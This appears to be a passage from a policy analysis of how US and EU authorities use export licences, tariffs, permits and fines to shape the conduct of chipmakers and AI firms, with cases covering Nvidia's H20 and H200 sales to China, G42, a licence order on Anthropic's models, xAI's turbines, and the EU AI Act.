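The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), required exporters to certify that shipments to China would not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States and would not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. The buyer had to screen its remote users, and the exporter had to list those based in China, Russia and several other countries.

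Most of these conditions protect American supply or confirm which chip is being shipped. The buyer does its own checks on how the chips are used. A laboratory in the United States can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not whether a Chinese company will later let the army use it.

BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when there is no presumption of refusal. The old presumption had prevented those applications and the lobbying that might have accompanied them.

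#### The government's share

The original 15 per cent arrangement had legal problems. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia said that by late August 2025 the government had not issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but under the January rule only exports from the United States qualified for case-by-case review. Chips bound for China therefore had to enter the United States first, where the laboratory tested them and customs collected the 25 per cent tariff. The government thus avoids calling the payment an export tax, although it falls on the same goods.

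#### How many chips arrived

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, and wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. After the reversal, H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. At 15 per cent, the US government's share would have been about $7.5 million. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

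Nvidia's H200 chips also reached China slowly. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences in July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

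Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), that figure covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper-generation chips, so the H200's share of it is unknown. If customs had collected the tariff on the full amount, the government would have received $600 million.

Washington had approved ten buyers, but many of the chips sold had not reached the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland, which may explain why so many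 chips stopped there.

The figures are hard to reconcile, because dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of the stored chips must have been sold in other quarters or not yet counted as sales, unless the Hong Kong figure is wrong.

On 17 November Kress said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had no such sales in its forecast. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in would be enough to explain the halt, but Nvidia's board was also under pressure over national security at the time. No American authority had withdrawn the licences, so the halt is not evidence about the power to withdraw them.

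### When permission can be bought or reversed

The 25 per cent tariff on H200 sales to China did not make the chip less useful to an army, so it did not solve the problem if the chip was too dangerous to sell. If the chip was safe to sell, there was no security reason for the tariff. Charging for sales makes the control look more like a tax, which keeps out the buyers who value the chip least, while a military laboratory or a leading developer is likely to value it most.

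There is a reasonable case for the new policy that does not depend on the money. Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controls should change as technology does and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Huang had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. A government could relax a control for these reasons without being influenced by anyone.

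Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, connects the H200 decision to Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump. But it notes that the administration never granted his request to sell Blackwell chips, so his access had limits. Records showing that officials set a technical standard before the lobbying began and applied it to every supplier would support Kessler's account.

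The reversals make access to officials more valuable to suppliers. A company that saw the H20 ban lifted within three months has reason to spend money on lobbying before redesigning a product or finding other customers. It may also expect to be able to negotiate any penalty for breaking the rules, although the H20 case concerned permission to sell, not punishment for an offence.

Frequent changes to licensing rules make American chips an unreliable supply for Chinese developers, even when the chips are available. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are consistent with that concern, but China has been building its own chip industry since well before these licences. Whatever Beijing's motive, its refusal shows that a licence gives leverage only if the other side wants what the authority is withholding. Chinese companies plainly wanted the chips, but their government was willing to make them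 do without, at least for a time, so Washington's conditions on H200 buyers had little effect while the chips remained in a warehouse.

### G42 and the Gulf

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Despite its strong state support, G42 had no domestic source of advanced chips. Its equipment suppliers included Huawei, and American officials worried that G42 would pass technology to China.

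G42 began to change before it received the chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of a House of Representatives committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The following month the company said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

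In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies signed an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that committed G42 to security and compliance standards. G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

| What G42 accepted | What it received |
|---|---|
| Removal of Huawei and other Chinese equipment | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
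| Sale of its stakes in Chinese companies | Use of advanced chips in data centres that Microsoft runs |
| Security and reporting requirements | In November 2025, approval to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips itself |
| Limits on who may use the computing power | A leading role in a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi |

The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 total 1.89 billion TPP, at 54,000 TPP per chip. That is about 157 times the amount that a data centre may make available to Chinese companies without a licence under the remote-access rule.

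G42 is one of the better examples of a state-backed company changing course to obtain something a foreign government controlled, in this case chips. The timing fits the theory of threats, since G42 acted while it still had much to gain and before anyone had blacklisted it. Microsoft's money and the prospect of American partners may have mattered as much as the chips.

It is harder to establish how much G42's conduct changed. Outsiders could see the sale of shares, but press reports said that management of G42's China fund passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. If so, G42 cut its ties while the sheikh's wider network kept some of them. Inspectors can verify that servers have been removed from a data centre, but Microsoft and US officials had access that the public did not. Neither government has published an inventory or audit results, so outsiders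 mostly have to rely on the parties' assurances.

Critics also question the timing of the approvals. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus and a plan to supply the Emirates with large numbers of American chips. Two weeks earlier MGX, an investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, had said it would use a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment. *The New York Times* examined the two deals in September 2025 and reported no evidence that one had been explicitly exchanged for the other. In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that investors backed by the sheikh had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty. World Liberty and the White House denied any connection with chip policy.

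The Biden administration had already approved chips for Microsoft's data centres in the Emirates, so political access cannot explain the whole relationship. In 2025 the scale changed, and G42 could buy chips directly. Showing that access mattered would require comparing G42's conditions with those imposed on an equally risky applicant without such connections. The Commerce Department approved the same quantity for Humain, a Saudi state-backed developer, on the same day, but Humain was also well connected, so it cannot serve as that comparison.

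The approval leaves Washington with some leverage, because 35,000 chips are a small fraction of the number planned for the campus and G42 will need more licences. That leverage will shrink as G42 accumulates chips. It also depends on American officials being willing to refuse a partner whose investments they have publicly welcomed.

### The licence order on Anthropic's models

American developers need no export licence to buy chips at home, and BIS cannot put them on the Entity List. However, in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one of them, Anthropic, to obtain export licences before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person.

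According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

The stated concern was the models' skill at cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, a preview version of its strongest model had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski call the security justification ostensible, which suggests some doubt. Their paper is a preprint based partly on law firms' summaries, so the directive itself would be better evidence of its exact terms.

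Few measures described so far changed conduct so quickly or completely. Anthropic stopped supplying the models at once, and went further than the order required by cutting off Americans too. It had more reason to obey than a smuggler does, because its service was public and officials could check within minutes whether the models were available. A company that sells to businesses and governments also cannot easily defy the Commerce Department, so p in the formula was close to one.

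The order restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from using them internally or building the next one. Its effect on what the company develops was therefore much less certain than its effect on customers' access.

The complete withdrawal did not last. The law firm Mayer Brown reported in June that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, and 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. These events do not show what the company had to offer in return, or whether the department granted general licences or dropped the requirement. It is therefore unclear whether the company changed its conduct by adding safeguards to regain access or simply waited for officials to relent.

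The remote-access rule later removed an unenforced control on model-weight exports in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. An order to a single company can be faster than a published rule, but other developers cannot read it in advance to learn what would lead to an order against them.

### xAI's gas turbines

The dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what can happen when a company starts an activity before seeking permission. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre there in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines, which emit pollutants that contribute to smog. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines on the site in 2025.

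The turbines had no air permits, and the county health department accepted that temporary turbines did not need them if they stayed for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, disagreed and announced in June 2025 that it would sue under the *Clean Air Act*. On 2 July the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and opponents appealed. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that large turbines of this kind need permits even when they are temporary.

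By then the data centre had been running for more than a year. xAI had also installed turbines for a second site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where officials again treated them as temporary.

A fine would have been a small expense for xAI, which raised $10 billion in the summer of 2025. The federal maximum that year was about $124,000 a day for each violation, or roughly $45 million for one violation lasting a full year. An order to switch off the turbines would have mattered far more, because the company was racing its competitors to train new models.

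Musk had unusual access to the federal government until he left his post there in May 2025, and Memphis wanted the investment. This may have made local officials more lenient, but the officials may also have believed in good faith that the exemption applied. Evidence that they had let less prominent companies run dozens of unpermitted turbines for a year would weaken the claim of special treatment.

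The permit had some effect on xAI's conduct by capping the number of turbines and limiting their emissions. But the authority had given up most of its leverage by letting the company operate while the application was pending. A chip supplier has to refuse delivery until the licence arrives, whereas xAI already had the turbines at Memphis and could turn them on itself.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

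The European Union relies more on fines. Under Article 101 of the *AI Act*, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay at most €600 million.

The maximum fine may be a poor guide to what companies actually pay. Under its law on digital platforms, the Commission can fine companies up to 10 per cent of revenue, but it fined Apple and Meta about 0.15 per cent each, or 1.5 per cent of the maximum. The same share of a €600 million maximum would be €9 million, which is unlikely to influence a developer that spends billions on computing power.

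The European Commission is not publicly known to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. This is weak evidence of leniency, because the Commission has only had the power to impose such fines since 2 August 2026, and investigations of large technology companies usually take much longer than a few months. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

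Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This would let the Commission take away something the developer still wants. It is not a licence, because developers do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model. Anthropic's response in June 2026 suggests that a developer running a public service would comply quickly. The Commission might find such an order hard to issue if European companies depended on the model, or if the US government seemed likely to respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over other European penalties.
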